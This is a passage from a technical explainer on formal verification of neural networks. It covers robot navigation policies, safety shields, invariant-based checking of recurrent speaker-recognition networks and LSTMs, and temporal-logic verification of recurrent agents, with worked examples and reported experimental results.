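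The verifier counted a violation only if the wrong action won by a set margin. For the collision queries, Amir and colleagues chose a margin larger than 75% of the gaps normally seen between the top two scores. For the loop queries, they divided that margin by the number of steps. Some adjustment was necessary because the three algorithms produce scores on very different scales. But the margin also makes an UNSAT result weaker. A policy can still pass if it drives into a wall when "forward" wins by less than the margin, and most of its ordinary decisions are won by less than that. The 752 and 778 failures are therefore minimum figures, and the two policies that passed are not proven free of collisions, even for a single step.

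### Policies that unlearn, and policies that are too careful

The five snapshots from each training run show whether a policy keeps what it has learned. Amir and colleagues looked for runs in which an earlier snapshot satisfied one of the full-turn properties and a later one violated it. Across 52 runs and two properties, they counted 21 such cases for DDQN, 10 for Reinforce and 1 for PPO. PPO's low count fits its design, which limits how far each update can change the policy. The DDQN count could be higher, since over half of DDQN's 12-step queries had no answer.

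They also measured excessive caution. They placed an obstacle straight ahead, left enough room on all sides, and used binary search to find the shortest distance at which the policy could still choose to drive forward. The search ran from 0.18 to 1 metre in steps of 0.01. The policy's "bravery score" is the inverse of the distance found.

Of the two surviving policies, one could move forward with an obstacle slightly more than 0.42 metres ahead, while the other never moved forward with an obstacle less than 0.88 metres ahead. The second policy could therefore fail to reach a target that has an obstacle close behind it. The policies' performance in training did not show this difference, as with the Auroras of similar reward.

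### Comparison with a faster search, and with the real robot

Gradient attacks search for violations using less computation than a verifier. They start from one input and repeatedly change it in the direction that most increases the score of the wrong action. Amir and colleagues ran one such method on all the collision queries, with 40 small changes per attempt and the same margin as for the verifier. It found 1,421 violations, while Marabou found 2,126. The share of known violations it found ranged from 53% for DDQN to 88% for Reinforce.

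The difference matters more for choosing policies than these totals suggest. The attack found no violation in 919 of the 2,340 collision queries, but the verifier found one in 705 of those. Someone who accepted policies because the attack had failed would have been wrong about three times out of four. Each attack started from only one point, the centre of the permitted range. More starting points would probably have narrowed the gap, although no number of them could prove that a violation is absent.

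The researchers then ran some of the rejected policies on a physical TurtleBot, which collided and got stuck in loops as the verifier had predicted. This confirms that the faults are not artefacts of the encoding. They demonstrated only selected cases, though, and did not report how often the faults occurred.

In one simulated example, the robot alternates forever between a right and a left turn, but adding an obstacle 30° to its left lets it break out of the loop and reach the target.

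### Properties as acceptance tests

Eliyahu and colleagues had proposed a related approach, verifying networks during training instead of after it. Developers would write down the properties a network must have, run whiRL at intervals, and stop training once the network satisfies them, much as software has to pass acceptance tests before release.

In their own trials, the test would not have helped anyone decide when to stop training, since Aurora passed no further properties after its first training episode. A TurtleBot policy can pass and then fail later in training, so developers would have to test every snapshot and deploy exactly the one that passed. If training stopped only when a policy passed all six properties, almost none of the TurtleBot runs would have stopped. On this evidence, the tests are better suited to choosing among finished networks than to deciding when to stop training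 one.

When a test fails, Eliyahu and colleagues suggest adding the counterexamples to the training data, or using them to find situations where a hand-written rule should override the network.

### A guard that works only where it is needed

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, analysed hundreds of navigation policies and found none that was safe for all inputs. Since they could not select a safe policy, they added a shield to the flawed ones. A shield is a program that checks an action before the agent carries it out and replaces it if it breaks a safety rule.

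An ordinary shield checks every action, which is slow. In Particle World, a simulation in which an agent with four distance sensors moves around a flat arena, the shield multiplied the running time by 31 to 40, yet it changed only 5% to 11% of the actions. Corsi and colleagues used verification to find out where the shield is unnecessary:

1. A tool called ε-ProVe splits the input space into boxes and tests sample points in each to estimate whether the policy is safe there.
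2. Marabou checks the boxes that look safe. If it finds a violation in one, that box counts as unsafe.
3. A clustering algorithm merges the unsafe boxes, of which Particle World had about 60,000, into fewer and larger ones. The larger boxes may include some safe inputs, which costs time but not safety.
4. A solver can shorten the description of these boxes further. The researchers left this step out of their main measurements because it made the lookup slightly slower.
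5. While the agent runs, it checks whether its current input lies in an unsafe box, and calls the shield only if it does.

For the five Particle World policies tested, the shield was active 29% to 45% of the time, and the running time fell to between 13 and 22 times that of the policy alone. In a robot navigation task similar to the TurtleBot's, the shield was active about 1% of the time with one policy and 62% with another.

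The guarantee was also weaker for the robot task, because Corsi and colleagues skipped the Marabou check to save time. They relied on sampling to identify the "safe" boxes, so those boxes are only probably safe. An obstacle can also stand between two lidar beams, where neither the policy nor the shield can detect it.

The rules in that study cover only collisions, so a shielded robot could still turn forever. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi et al., 2024) adds a rule against returning to the same region within a set number of steps. Extra rules can conflict and leave the robot with no permitted action, so the method proves before deployment that the robot will always have at least one permitted action, provided its movements are predictable.

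*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) applies guided shielding to robots controlled by large pretrained models, which are far too big to verify. The large model interprets images and instructions and passes a short list of numbers to a small network with two layers of 32 neurons. The small network also receives the safety sensor readings and chooses the action. The paper analyses only this small network and allows the large model's numbers to take any value in their range, so the result does not depend on what the large model perceives.

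In simulation, the shielded robots broke no safety rules, and the shield replaced at most 1.13% of actions. The shield sometimes lowered the success rate noticeably, in one robot's case from 80.1% to 68.2%. In 18 runs on a real robot, the collision rate was 27.8% without the shield and zero with it, and the success rate was 61.1% either way. These guarantees are also probabilistic, because the analysis relies on ε-ProVe.

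### Could the violations be too rare to matter?

Every TurtleBot policy had succeeded in at least 96% of its training runs, so one could object that the verifier rejected nearly all of them over situations a robot would hardly ever meet. A SAT answer provides one example of a violation but doesn't show how often violations occur.

The objection is stronger for policies that choose at random. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that their method detects only that such a policy may commit a violation, not how likely the violation is. Random choice also gets a policy out of loops. If a policy picks each of two alternating turns with a probability of 99%, it completes both turns about 98% of the time, so it would leave the loop after roughly 50 rounds on average.

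Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, responded to this uncertainty by measuring how much of the input space is unsafe, then starting agents near the unsafe inputs and counting collisions. In a simple grid world, less than 0.1% of the input space was unsafe. The agents had no collisions in 500 ordinary episodes (about 120,000 actions), but they collided in 1–2% of runs that started near the unsafe inputs. In robot navigation, 0.8–2.8% of the input space was unsafe, and the collision rate rose from 1–2% in ordinary tests to 17–23% near the unsafe inputs.

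To check whether these were simply difficult places to start, the researchers started four other navigation policies where the first one was unsafe. Their collision rates stayed between 1% and 3%, so each policy has its own weak spots. These weak spots also move during training, so fixing one may create another.

This is good evidence that the violations lead to actual collisions. It doesn't show that they are common, because the researchers deliberately chose dangerous starting points. The unsafe share of the input space doesn't measure how often violations occur either, since a robot meets some inputs far more often than others. In the 2026 experiments with large models, the analysis left 21% of the input space uncertified in the indoor task, but the shield replaced only 0.12% of actions. In the outdoor task, the uncertified share was smaller, at 17%, but the shield replaced more actions,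 0.74%.

Rare faults can matter, and ordinary testing often misses them. The five Particle World policies had no collisions in 100 trials each, but in a separate measurement without the shield, their collision rates were 0.21% to 0.62%. If those are rates per run, a policy that collides in 0.33% of runs has about a 72% chance of completing 100 trials without a collision, but would almost certainly collide at least once over thousands of runs.

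Marzari and colleagues list rare failures over long runs among the field's open problems, because worst-case methods either miss them or greatly overstate them. Estimating how often a TurtleBot policy would fail requires assuming which arenas it will encounter and how often, an assumption the worst-case queries are designed to avoid.

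## Speaker recognition: invariants in place of unrolling for recurrent networks

Unlike the TurtleBot policies, a recurrent network has memory, so its output also depends on earlier inputs. Speaker-recognition systems often use recurrent networks because a voice recording is a sequence of short pieces that varies in length. One can unroll a recurrent network like a policy, but Jacoby and colleagues found a way to check it with a single copy of the network, whatever the number of steps. Their tool, RnnVerify, uses Marabou and an invariant that bounds the values in the network's memory at each step.

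### Unrolling a recurrent network

whiRL needs constraints to link its copies of a policy, but in a recurrent network the memory units already provide the link. To unroll the network, one removes the memory units and connects each neuron directly to the next copy. The one-neuron network introduced at the start, which computes max(0, memory + input), becomes the following over five steps:

h₁ = max(0, x₁), h₂ = max(0, h₁ + x₂), …, h₅ = max(0, h₄ + x₅)

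This is a feed-forward network with five inputs. If every input lies between −3 and 3, the value rises by at most 3 per step, so no output exceeds 15. A query for an output of 16 or more is therefore UNSAT.

The translation is exact, but every step after the first needs another copy of the memory neurons. With n memory units and T steps, that adds (T − 1) × n neurons, even if only the last output matters and the layers without memory need just one copy. Speaker recognition can involve hundreds of steps, so the unrolled network can become too large to verify. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025), which covers recurrent policies acting in an environment, describes the same drawback.

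### A snapshot of one step

Jacoby and colleagues keep one copy of the network, turn each memory unit into an ordinary input, and add an input t for the time step. The resulting "snapshot network" represents the recurrent network at an unspecified time step. In the example, its inputs are x, m and t, and its output is max(0, m + x).

Without further constraints, the verifier could choose any memory value, such as m = 1,000. An invariant prevents this by bounding m as a function of t. Here it is m ≤ 3(t − 1), because by step t the network has processed t − 1 inputs of at most 3 each. The proof for five steps has three parts:

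1. In the initial case, t = 1 and the memory is 0. The bound is 3(1 − 1) = 0, so it holds.
2. The inductive query assumes the bound at step t and looks for a violation at step t + 1. The next memory value is the neuron's current value, so the verifier looks for −3 ≤ x ≤ 3 and m ≤ 3(t − 1) with max(0, m + x) > 3t. Since m + x is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, the query is UNSAT.
3. The final query looks for a bad output under the invariant: −3 ≤ x ≤ 3, 1 ≤ t ≤ 5, m ≤ 3(t − 1) and an output of at least 16. The memory is at most 12 and the output at most 15, so this query is UNSAT too.

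For 180 steps instead of five, only the upper limit on t changes, and the network stays the same size.

The invariant may allow memory values that never occur at step t, so the snapshot query is an over-approximation and a SAT answer is inconclusive. The construction also requires conditions that are the same at every step, such as "each input lies between −3 and 3", or that change linearly with t.

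### Searching for the slope

To find numbers like the 3 in the invariant, RnnVerify considers only bounds of the form m ≤ α(t − 1) and lower bounds of the same form. With a single memory unit, a binary search can find the slope α. If the inductive query is SAT, the bound is too tight and α must rise. If the inductive query is UNSAT but the final query is SAT, the bound is too loose and α must fall.

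Suppose the search for the example starts with the range from −8 to 8:

- α = 0 fails the inductive query, because an input of 3 at the first step already makes the memory 3.
- α = 4 passes, but it allows a memory of 16 at step 5 and therefore an output of 19, so the final query is SAT.
- α = 2 fails for the same reason as 0.
- α = 3 passes both queries, and the proof is complete.

If the range shrinks to almost nothing without a proof, the search stops. The property may be false, or it may need an invariant of another shape. For example, suppose the memory had a weight of 2 instead of 1. At t = 2 the bound would allow m = α, and an input of 3 would then give 2α + 3. This exceeds the limit of 2α for every α, so no slope would work, even though the memory at step 3 can never exceed 9.

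### When memory units affect each other

A binary search is not enough if one layer has several memory units. Jacoby and colleagues give an example with two, m₁ and m₂, and the neurons

- h₁ = max(0, m₁ + m₂ − x)
- h₂ = max(0, −m₁ + m₂ + x)

Inputs again lie between −3 and 3. Neither memory value can be negative, so only the upper slopes are in question.

Suppose the slopes are 8 for m₁ and 0 for m₂. The bound on m₁ passes, since h₁ is at most 8(t − 1) + 3, which is less than 8t. The bound on m₂ fails, since an input of 3 makes h₂ = 3 at the first step. Raising its slope to 3 fixes this, because h₂ is then at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t. (The paper raises the slope only to 2, which is too low for m₂ and would not disturb m₁ within three steps.)

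But the bound on m₁ relied on m₂ being 0. At t = 3, m₁ can now be 16 and m₂ can be 6, so h₁ can reach 16 + 6 + 3 = 25, which exceeds the limit of 24. Slopes of 9 and 3 work up to t = 3, where h₁ is at most 18 + 6 + 3 = 27, which equals the limit. They fail at t = 4, where h₁ can reach 39 but the limit is 36.

With a slope of 3 for m₂, the condition on the slope α of m₁ is

α(t − 1) + 3(t − 1) + 3 ≤ αt

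which simplifies to α ≥ 3t. The slope must therefore be at least three times the horizon, and a larger slope for m₂ would only raise this requirement. For 20 steps it is 60, and the bound on m₁ at the last step is 60 × 19 = 1,140. Doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the bound.

Most of this growth comes from bounding the two units separately. At t = 3, the invariant allows m₁ = 18 and m₂ = 6 together. In real runs, their sum at that step is at most 6, so h₁ never exceeds 9, a third of what the invariant allows.

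RnnVerify finds compatible slopes with mixed-integer linear programming, where some variables must be whole numbers. Variables limited to 0 or 1 represent whether each ReLU is active. The slopes are unknowns, and the solver minimizes the sum of the upper slopes minus the sum of the lower ones, which usually gives tight bounds. In the example with three steps, this gives 9 and 3. If the final query is still SAT, RnnVerify uses the solver to find a tighter invariant and tries again.

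This program contains every time step from 1 to T, but only for one layer at a time, and it was never the bottleneck in the experiments. Jacoby and colleagues also describe a version that adjusts one slope at a time without such a solver. That version needed less computation per attempt but more attempts.

If the network has several recurrent layers, RnnVerify works through them in order and uses the bounds on earlier layers to prove those on later ones. In the paper's example, a second-layer neuron adds up the values of the one-neuron network, and the paper bounds its memory by 9(t − 1) for five steps. This bound holds in every run, but it fails the inductive query, which uses only the bound itself. At t = 5 the bound allows a memory of 36, the first layer can contribute 15, and the sum of 51 exceeds the limit of 45. The smallest slope that passes is 15, which is too loose to prove the example's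 property that the output stays below 60.

### What RnnVerify proved

Jacoby and colleagues trained six speaker-recognition networks of about 220 neurons each. Each network receives 40 numbers per time step and outputs a score for each of 20 possible speakers. It has one or two recurrent layers with two to eight memory units each, followed by five layers of 32 neurons without memory.

They chose 25 random inputs and tested every horizon from 2 to 20 steps, which gives 6 × 25 × 19 = 2,850 queries. Each query allowed each of the 40 numbers to change by up to 0.01 at every step. The verifier checked whether the original runner-up could then score at least as high as the original winner at the last step.

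RnnVerify proved that this was impossible in 1,919 queries, or 67%. The other 931 were inconclusive. The median time was 5.39 seconds, the average 48.67 seconds and the maximum about 95 minutes. Inductive queries took 85% of the total time.

The success rate depended strongly on the number of memory units and steps. The table shows how many of the 25 inputs RnnVerify proved robust.

| Memory units per recurrent layer | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
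|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 and 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 and 2 | 25 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 |
| 4 and 4 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 25 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With eight units in one layer, the method almost stopped working after two steps. Each extra unit adds a separate bound, and each bound can loosen the others, as in the two-unit example.

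To compare RnnVerify with RNSVerify, an older tool that uses unrolling, the researchers trained a smaller network that RNSVerify could handle. RnnVerify answered a 180-step query in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify timed out after 24 hours. This shows that the number of steps has little effect on RnnVerify's running time, but only on a network small enough for linear bounds to suffice.

The test was also narrow. Each of the 25 inputs repeated a single set of 40 numbers at every step, so only the small perturbations could vary over time. Real speech changes constantly, so a snapshot query would need either one input range wide enough for the whole recording or a range that moves linearly with t. Jacoby and colleagues acknowledge that the limit of 0.01 was arbitrary. The queries also compared the winner only with the runner-up, so a proof does not rule out a third speaker winning.

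### Why linear bounds become too loose

In the one-neuron example, the memory can grow by 3 at every step, so the linear bound is exact. Jacoby and colleagues observed that the values in their trained networks usually do not grow much over time, whereas the bounds keep rising.

Suppose the neuron keeps half of its memory and computes max(0, 0.5m + x), with inputs between −3 and 3. Its largest possible values are 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on, which approach 6 but never reach it. The smallest slope that passes the inductive query is still 3, because the memory can be 3 after the first step. At step 20 the invariant therefore allows a memory of 57 and an output of 31.5. The output always stays below 7, but RnnVerify's linear invariant can prove this for at most three steps.

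The constant bound m ≤ 6 would suffice for any number of steps, since 0.5 × 6 + 3 = 6. A bound of the form α(t − 1) cannot express this constant, because α(t − 1) is 0 at t = 1.

### Counterexamples for a network reported as robust

*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2023) applies a different method to the same benchmarks. The method computes the set of all values the memory can have after each step and describes that set with linear constraints. These constraints capture how the units vary together, which separate bounds on each unit cannot do.

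The exact version splits a set in two whenever a ReLU could be either active or inactive. On the small network, it was about ten times as fast as RNSVerify at 20 steps. A single set was enough for some inputs at every horizon tested, but for one input the number of sets rose from 3 at five steps to 4,181 at 20. A faster version avoids splitting by enclosing both cases of the ReLU in a triangle, but some of its answers are inconclusive.

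Tran and colleagues found perturbations that changed the recognized speaker for 12 of the 25 inputs at 20 steps. Jacoby and colleagues had reported that this network was robust for all 25. The two results may be compatible, because Tran and colleagues counted a change to any other speaker, not just to the runner-up. RNSVerify, which is also exact, had given the same results as RnnVerify on the original queries.

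It is harder to explain why RnnVerify still reported all 25 inputs as robust when they raised the permitted perturbation from 0.01 to 1. There may be an error in the tool or in how they ran it. One could check by running the counterexamples through the network to see whether the runner-up ever scores higher than the original top label. If it does, RnnVerify gave a false proof, and its other results would need checking too.

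On the six larger networks, the faster star method proved robustness in 2,463 of the 2,850 cases, even though it had to exclude all 19 other speakers. Tran and colleagues report a total of 2,191 for RnnVerify, but the counts they list add up to 1,918, almost exactly the original figure, so they seem to have understated their improvement. The gain was largest for the network with eight memory units, where the star method proved 17 cases at 20 steps and RnnVerify proved 2. For the network with two layers of two units, the star method proved only 9 cases, while RnnVerify proved 25, and it took about 92 seconds per case compared with RnnVerify's 8.

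### LSTMs

Jacoby and colleagues left out long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a widely used kind of recurrent network. An LSTM controls its memory with gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of a value to keep, add or output. The network applies a gate by multiplying it by another value that also depends on the input. The gates and values come from smooth S-shaped functions, so neither they nor their products are piecewise linear.

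Verifiers for LSTMs therefore enclose the curved surface of each product between two planes, one above and one below. Prover (2021) chooses the planes that lie closest to the surface on average. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, present DeepPrism, which minimizes the volume between the planes plus a term that favours a smaller surface area. They attribute the improvement to choosing both planes together, but their formula splits into a separate problem for each plane. The improvement therefore probably comes from the surface-area term, which penalizes steeply tilted planes.

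In the tests on handwritten digits, each image is cut into strips that the LSTM reads one after another. With four strips, one layer of 32 hidden neurons and a perturbation of 0.012, DeepPrism verified 83% of the images and Prover 45%. With seven strips, DeepPrism verified 53% and Prover 14%. On spoken digits and commands, DeepPrism was at most three percentage points ahead wherever results for both tools are available.

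*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) adds case splits for smooth functions and products to α,β-CROWN. On a seven-strip LSTM with a perturbation of 0.01, it verified 84 of 100 images, compared with Prover's 63. An attack had found counterexamples for two of the images, so at most 98 could be verified. Most of the gain came from α,β-CROWN's better bounds, which verified 82 images without splitting. On LSTMs that classify small colour photographs in four steps, the full method verified only 20 and 14 of 100 harder cases.

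### Splitting the neurons that cause the most error

*Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, June 2026) addresses how errors build up over a sequence. It starts from a method that encloses each neuron's function between two straight lines and passes the resulting bounds from step to step. For a ReLU, the lines are exact if the input is always positive or always negative. If the input can lie anywhere between −0.04 and 0.09, the upper line allows an output of about 0.028 for an input of 0, where the true output is 0. Because the network is recurrent, this error carries into the bounds at every later step.

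When the bounds are too loose for a proof, the method picks a ReLU neuron whose input could be positive or negative and checks the two cases separately, which makes the ReLU exact in each. To decide where to split, it estimates how much each neuron contributes to the winning score, keeps the top five candidates and splits the earliest ones first. The researchers allowed at most 31 refinements per configuration to limit the number of cases.

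They tested ReLU and hyperbolic-tangent networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons on 50 inputs per dataset, and raised the permitted perturbation in increments of 0.001 until the original method failed. Splitting then often made the proof succeed, but less often on longer sequences. For ReLU networks with 64 hidden neurons on colour photographs, it succeeded in 32 of 50 cases at 8 steps and 12 of 50 at 32 steps. For the same kind of network on pen strokes of handwritten digits, it succeeded in 10 of 50 cases at 30 steps and 3 of 50 at 45. For LSTMs with eight hidden neurons, it succeeded in 38 of 49 cases at two steps and 15 of 50 at seven.

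A case counts as rescued if the refined method succeeded at the first perturbation where the original failed, so the improvement may be as small as 0.001. As with RnnVerify, a failed proof does not show that the network is vulnerable.

### Bounds for inputs of unlimited length

All of these methods work only if the horizon is known in advance. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) removes that requirement for some networks. It uses the simplest kind of bound, an interval for each memory value, and updates the intervals at every step.

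Their main result concerns networks whose memory follows the rule

new memory = a × old memory + u

where a lies between 0 and 1, and both a and u depend on the input but not on the memory. Mamba, a language-model design that reads text with a memory of fixed size, works this way, as do versions of two related designs, S4D and minGRU. Xie and Alanwar prove that intervals lose no further precision from step to step in such a layer, once the ranges of a and u are known. If a = 0.5 and u lies between −3 and 3, the interval grows towards −6 to 6 and stays within it. The limit follows directly from 3 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 6, so its cost doesn't depend on the number of steps. It is the kind of constant bound that RnnVerify's template cannot express.

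For networks with several such layers, they derived a certificate for a document that follows any number of copies of a fixed text, where every word may be perturbed. They tested it on two-layer networks that classify film reviews as positive or negative. When the networks were trained in the ordinary way, the certificate covered at most 0.5% of the documents, even with tiny perturbations.

Including the certificate in the training objective helped considerably. With this training, minGRU-type networks had 83.7% accuracy on unmodified reviews and were certified against synonym substitution on 72.2% of the documents. The length of their memory was also capped. After 4,096 further words, they retained no detectable information about the review, so the guarantee for long texts holds partly because the networks forget earlier text. With Mamba, the same approach reduced accuracy to below 78% in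 two of three training runs.

Intervals work much less well for LSTMs and other gated networks whose gates depend on the memory. Xie and Alanwar illustrate one cause with two memory values that follow

- new m₁ = 0.6 × (m₁ + m₂) plus an input term
- new m₂ = 0.6 × (−m₁ + m₂) plus an input term

Apart from the factor 0.6, this is the same pattern of signs as in Jacoby and colleagues' two-unit example. Each step rotates the pair of values by 45 degrees and shrinks it by about 15%, so the true values stay bounded. But separate intervals for m₁ and m₂ form a box with sides parallel to the axes, and containing the rotated box requires a larger box of this kind. The intervals therefore grow without limit, by a factor that approaches 1.2 per step.

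They also construct an LSTM with two hidden neurons whose true range shrinks to zero as the perturbation shrinks to zero, while its interval stays at least 0.94 wide on long inputs, almost half of the full range from −1 to 1. They tested trained LSTMs and GRUs, a related gated design, by perturbing one word at varying distances from the end of the text. When the word was 128 or more words from the end, intervals could not certify any perturbation.

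Zonotopes, shapes that record how values vary together, worked over longer distances. For most documents, they could certify perturbations at least a tenth as large as those for the last word, even for words up to 128 positions earlier in GRUs and 512 in LSTMs. This distance grew with the number of terms they were allowed to store. It is still unknown whether any description of fixed size can give useful bounds for gated networks at every length.

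## Agents with memory: checking temporal logic properties in an environment

A recurrent policy has memory, like the speaker-recognition networks, but unlike their outputs, its actions change its next observation. A verifier therefore has to track both the environment's state and the contents of the memory from step to step. Most of the work on verifying such policies comes from a group around Alessio Lomuscio at Imperial College London. The group describes the desired behaviour in temporal logic and uses a different kind of solver from Marabou.

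### Two formulas in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about how a system changes over time. Linear temporal logic (LTL) makes statements about a single run, and a system satisfies a formula if all its runs do. Here the basic statements are linear inequalities on the environment's state. Two examples concern a pole balanced on a cart and a pendulum:

- □(θ ≤ ε) means "at every step from now on, the pole's angle θ is at most ε".
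- ◇(y ≥ 1 − ε) means "now or at some later step, the pendulum's tip is at a height of at least 1 − ε".

The pole's formula is a safety property and the pendulum's is a liveness property. Users can also nest the two symbols. If p stands for "the robot is at its charger", □◇p means the robot keeps coming back to the charger, and ◇□p means it eventually goes there and stays. A formula is bounded if it has a time limit, such as "p within two steps", which means that p holds now, after one step or after two.

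### Unrolling the agent and its environment

Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues knew of no earlier method for verifying recurrent agents when they wrote *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (2019). Their tool, RNSVerify, checks whether a condition holds after exactly k steps, or whether one condition holds until another becomes true within k steps. RNSVerify later timed out in the comparison with RnnVerify.

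An action at step 3 depends on the observations at steps 1, 2 and 3. RNSVerify builds a separate unrolled network for each action, and each network starts from the first observation. Eight actions therefore need 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 copies of the recurrent layer, although eight would be enough if each step reused the memory from the previous step.

The test compared two ways of unrolling a pendulum policy that has 16 recurrent neurons and receives the pendulum's angle and speed as its observation at each step. The first multiplies every observation by the input weights at the start, so it carries 16 numbers forward for each observation until that observation is needed. The second carries only the two original numbers. At eight steps, the second method reduced the number of constraints from 13,881 to 6,181 and the time for the slowest query from 693 seconds to 32.

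The pendulum starts upright or slightly to the right, and after n steps it should be no more than a small angle to the left. In one counterexample, it starts exactly upright and at rest, but the policy pushes it left at every step. After three steps it is 0.046 radians to the left, just over the limit of π/70 ≈ 0.045.

RNSVerify uses Gurobi, a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, instead of an SMT solver. The unrolled problem is the same, but the solvers represent the two cases of a ReLU differently. Marabou splits them during its search, whereas a mixed-integer program has a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. If a ReLU's input x lies between −2 and 3, these constraints describe its output y:

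y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ 3δ, y ≤ x + 2(1 − δ)

The constraints force y = x when δ = 1 and y = 0 when δ = 0. Akintunde and colleagues see no reason why an SMT solver could not do this step instead. Their group's later methods also use mixed-integer programs.

### Environments with several possible outcomes

In the 2019 model, each action had exactly one outcome. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) allows several possible outcomes, but only for agents without memory. The possible runs then form a tree, and the paper uses a bounded version of computation tree logic (CTL), which can describe what happens on every branch or on at least one.

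They tested an aircraft collision-avoidance system made of nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons. Once per second, it advises the pilot whether to climb or descend. The model gives the pilot up to three possible accelerations per step, so six steps can produce up to 3⁶ = 729 branches. The property requires the two aircraft to be more than 100 feet apart vertically after k steps on every branch.

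Putting all branches into one mixed-integer program was much slower than solving a separate program for each branch, with eight running in parallel. When the aircraft was initially descending at 19.5 feet per second, the property held, but the single program took more than two hours for four or more steps. The separate programs proved the property for six steps in about 13 minutes.

The tool found a violation at 22.5 feet per second. The other aircraft starts 129 feet below, and the system advises climbing at every step. If the pilot accelerates as gently as the model allows, the aircraft still sinks by 31 feet in three seconds, which leaves a gap of less than 98 feet. This is not yet a near-collision, because the encounter starts 25 seconds before the aircraft lose their horizontal separation, so 22 seconds remain.

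For some advisories, the pilot can choose any acceleration between a quarter and a third of gravity, but the model includes only three values from that range. The transition relation therefore omits some real behaviour, and the proofs do not automatically cover a pilot who chooses another value in the range.

### What an algorithm can and cannot decide

An exact solver with enough time always gets an answer for a fixed number of steps, because the unrolled problem contains finitely many ReLUs. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* proves that checking any bounded LTL formula is decidable for agents with memory, provided that linear constraints can describe the whole system. Akintunde and colleagues showed in 2020 that verifying bounded safety is coNP-complete for agents without memory, so finding a violation is NP-complete, as it is for a single decision.

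Whether the system ever reaches a given condition is undecidable if the number of steps is unlimited. The same is true for a ReLU network that runs on its own output. The 2020 proof uses the system to simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. If the symbols are 0, 1 and 2, the digits of a single number can store the tape on one side of the machine's reading head. For example, 0.1202 stores the symbols 1, 2, 0 and 2. Multiplying it by 10 gives 1.202, whose whole part is the next symbol and whose remainder is the rest of the tape. Each step of the system performs one step of the machine. Deciding whether the system ever reaches the accepting state would therefore mean deciding whether an arbitrary program halts, which no algorithm can do in every case.

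*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* objects that a later version of this proof uses ReLUs to compute the whole part of a number, which jumps at every integer, while a ReLU network is continuous. The objection is correct for arbitrary numbers, but the proof only uses numbers written with the digits 0, 1 and 2, which always lie between 0 and 0.23, 1 and 1.23, or 2 and 2.23. A continuous function can rise in the gaps between these ranges and still give the right answer wherever the proof uses it. The 2025 paper also has its own proof for recurrent policies, based on earlier results that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine.

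### Narrowing the problem before the solver starts

Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, removed the repeated unrolling. They made the memory a set of variables that each step passes to the next, so eight actions need only eight copies of the network. The 2025 method extends this encoding to several agents and to all of LTL, and adds a quick calculation before the solver starts:

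1. It rewrites the bounded formula as a combination of conditions on individual steps.
2. It takes the ranges of the initial state and memory and computes the resulting ranges after each step, passing them through both the agent and the environment. If these ranges already satisfy the formula, the proof is complete.
3. Otherwise, it uses the ranges to find ReLUs whose input is never negative or never positive, and fixes their binary variables.
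4. Gurobi solves the remaining mixed-integer program exactly.

The paper illustrates this with a small recurrent network. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and its memory z starts at 0:

- a = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- new z = ReLU(a − b + old z)

Suppose z must not exceed 2. The variable a ranges from 0 to 1 and b from 0 to 2, so a − b is at most 1. By this calculation, z is at most 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three, so the ranges prove the property for two steps but not for three.

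They also show that x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so b equals x₁ + x₂ and its binary variable is always 1. Over three steps, this reduces the number of undecided ReLUs from nine to six, and the combinations from 512 to 64. The solver can then establish that a − b is never positive, since it equals −2x₁ if x₂ is at least x₁, and −x₁ − x₂ otherwise. The memory therefore stays at 0. The ranges alone could not establish this because they don't capture the dependence of a and b on the same inputs.

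The main comparison uses a simulated lunar lander in wind, with a policy that has two recurrent layers of 32 neurons. The property limits the lander's tilt after a given number of steps. The table shows the times in seconds for three limits.

| Steps | RNSVerify (2019) | Memory as variables (2023) | With ranges (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 | 6–7 | 0.1 or less |
| 3 | 414–440 | 26–29 | 0.2–15 |
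| 5 | 7,972–8,649 | 78–84 | 50–56 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392–2,241 | 396–553 |

At ten steps, the new method is 3.5 to 4 times as fast as the 2023 one, less than the order of magnitude described in the paper's abstract. Passing the memory on as variables had earlier brought a larger gain, making five-step queries about 100 times faster. The ranges help most at the start, where they can settle a query without the solver.

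### Properties of unlimited runs

A bounded search can refute an "always" property but cannot prove one, and it can sometimes prove an "eventually" property. To prove an "always" property, the 2025 method searches in two ways for an invariant that covers both the environment's state and the agent's memory.

One search starts with the set of initial states and repeatedly adds the successors of the states in it. If a step adds nothing new, the set contains every state the system can reach. This settles the earlier example that k-induction could not prove for any k, in which the policy is 2·ReLU(x − 2) and the initial states lie between 0 and 1. Every initial state leads to 0, which is already in the set, so the first step adds nothing new.

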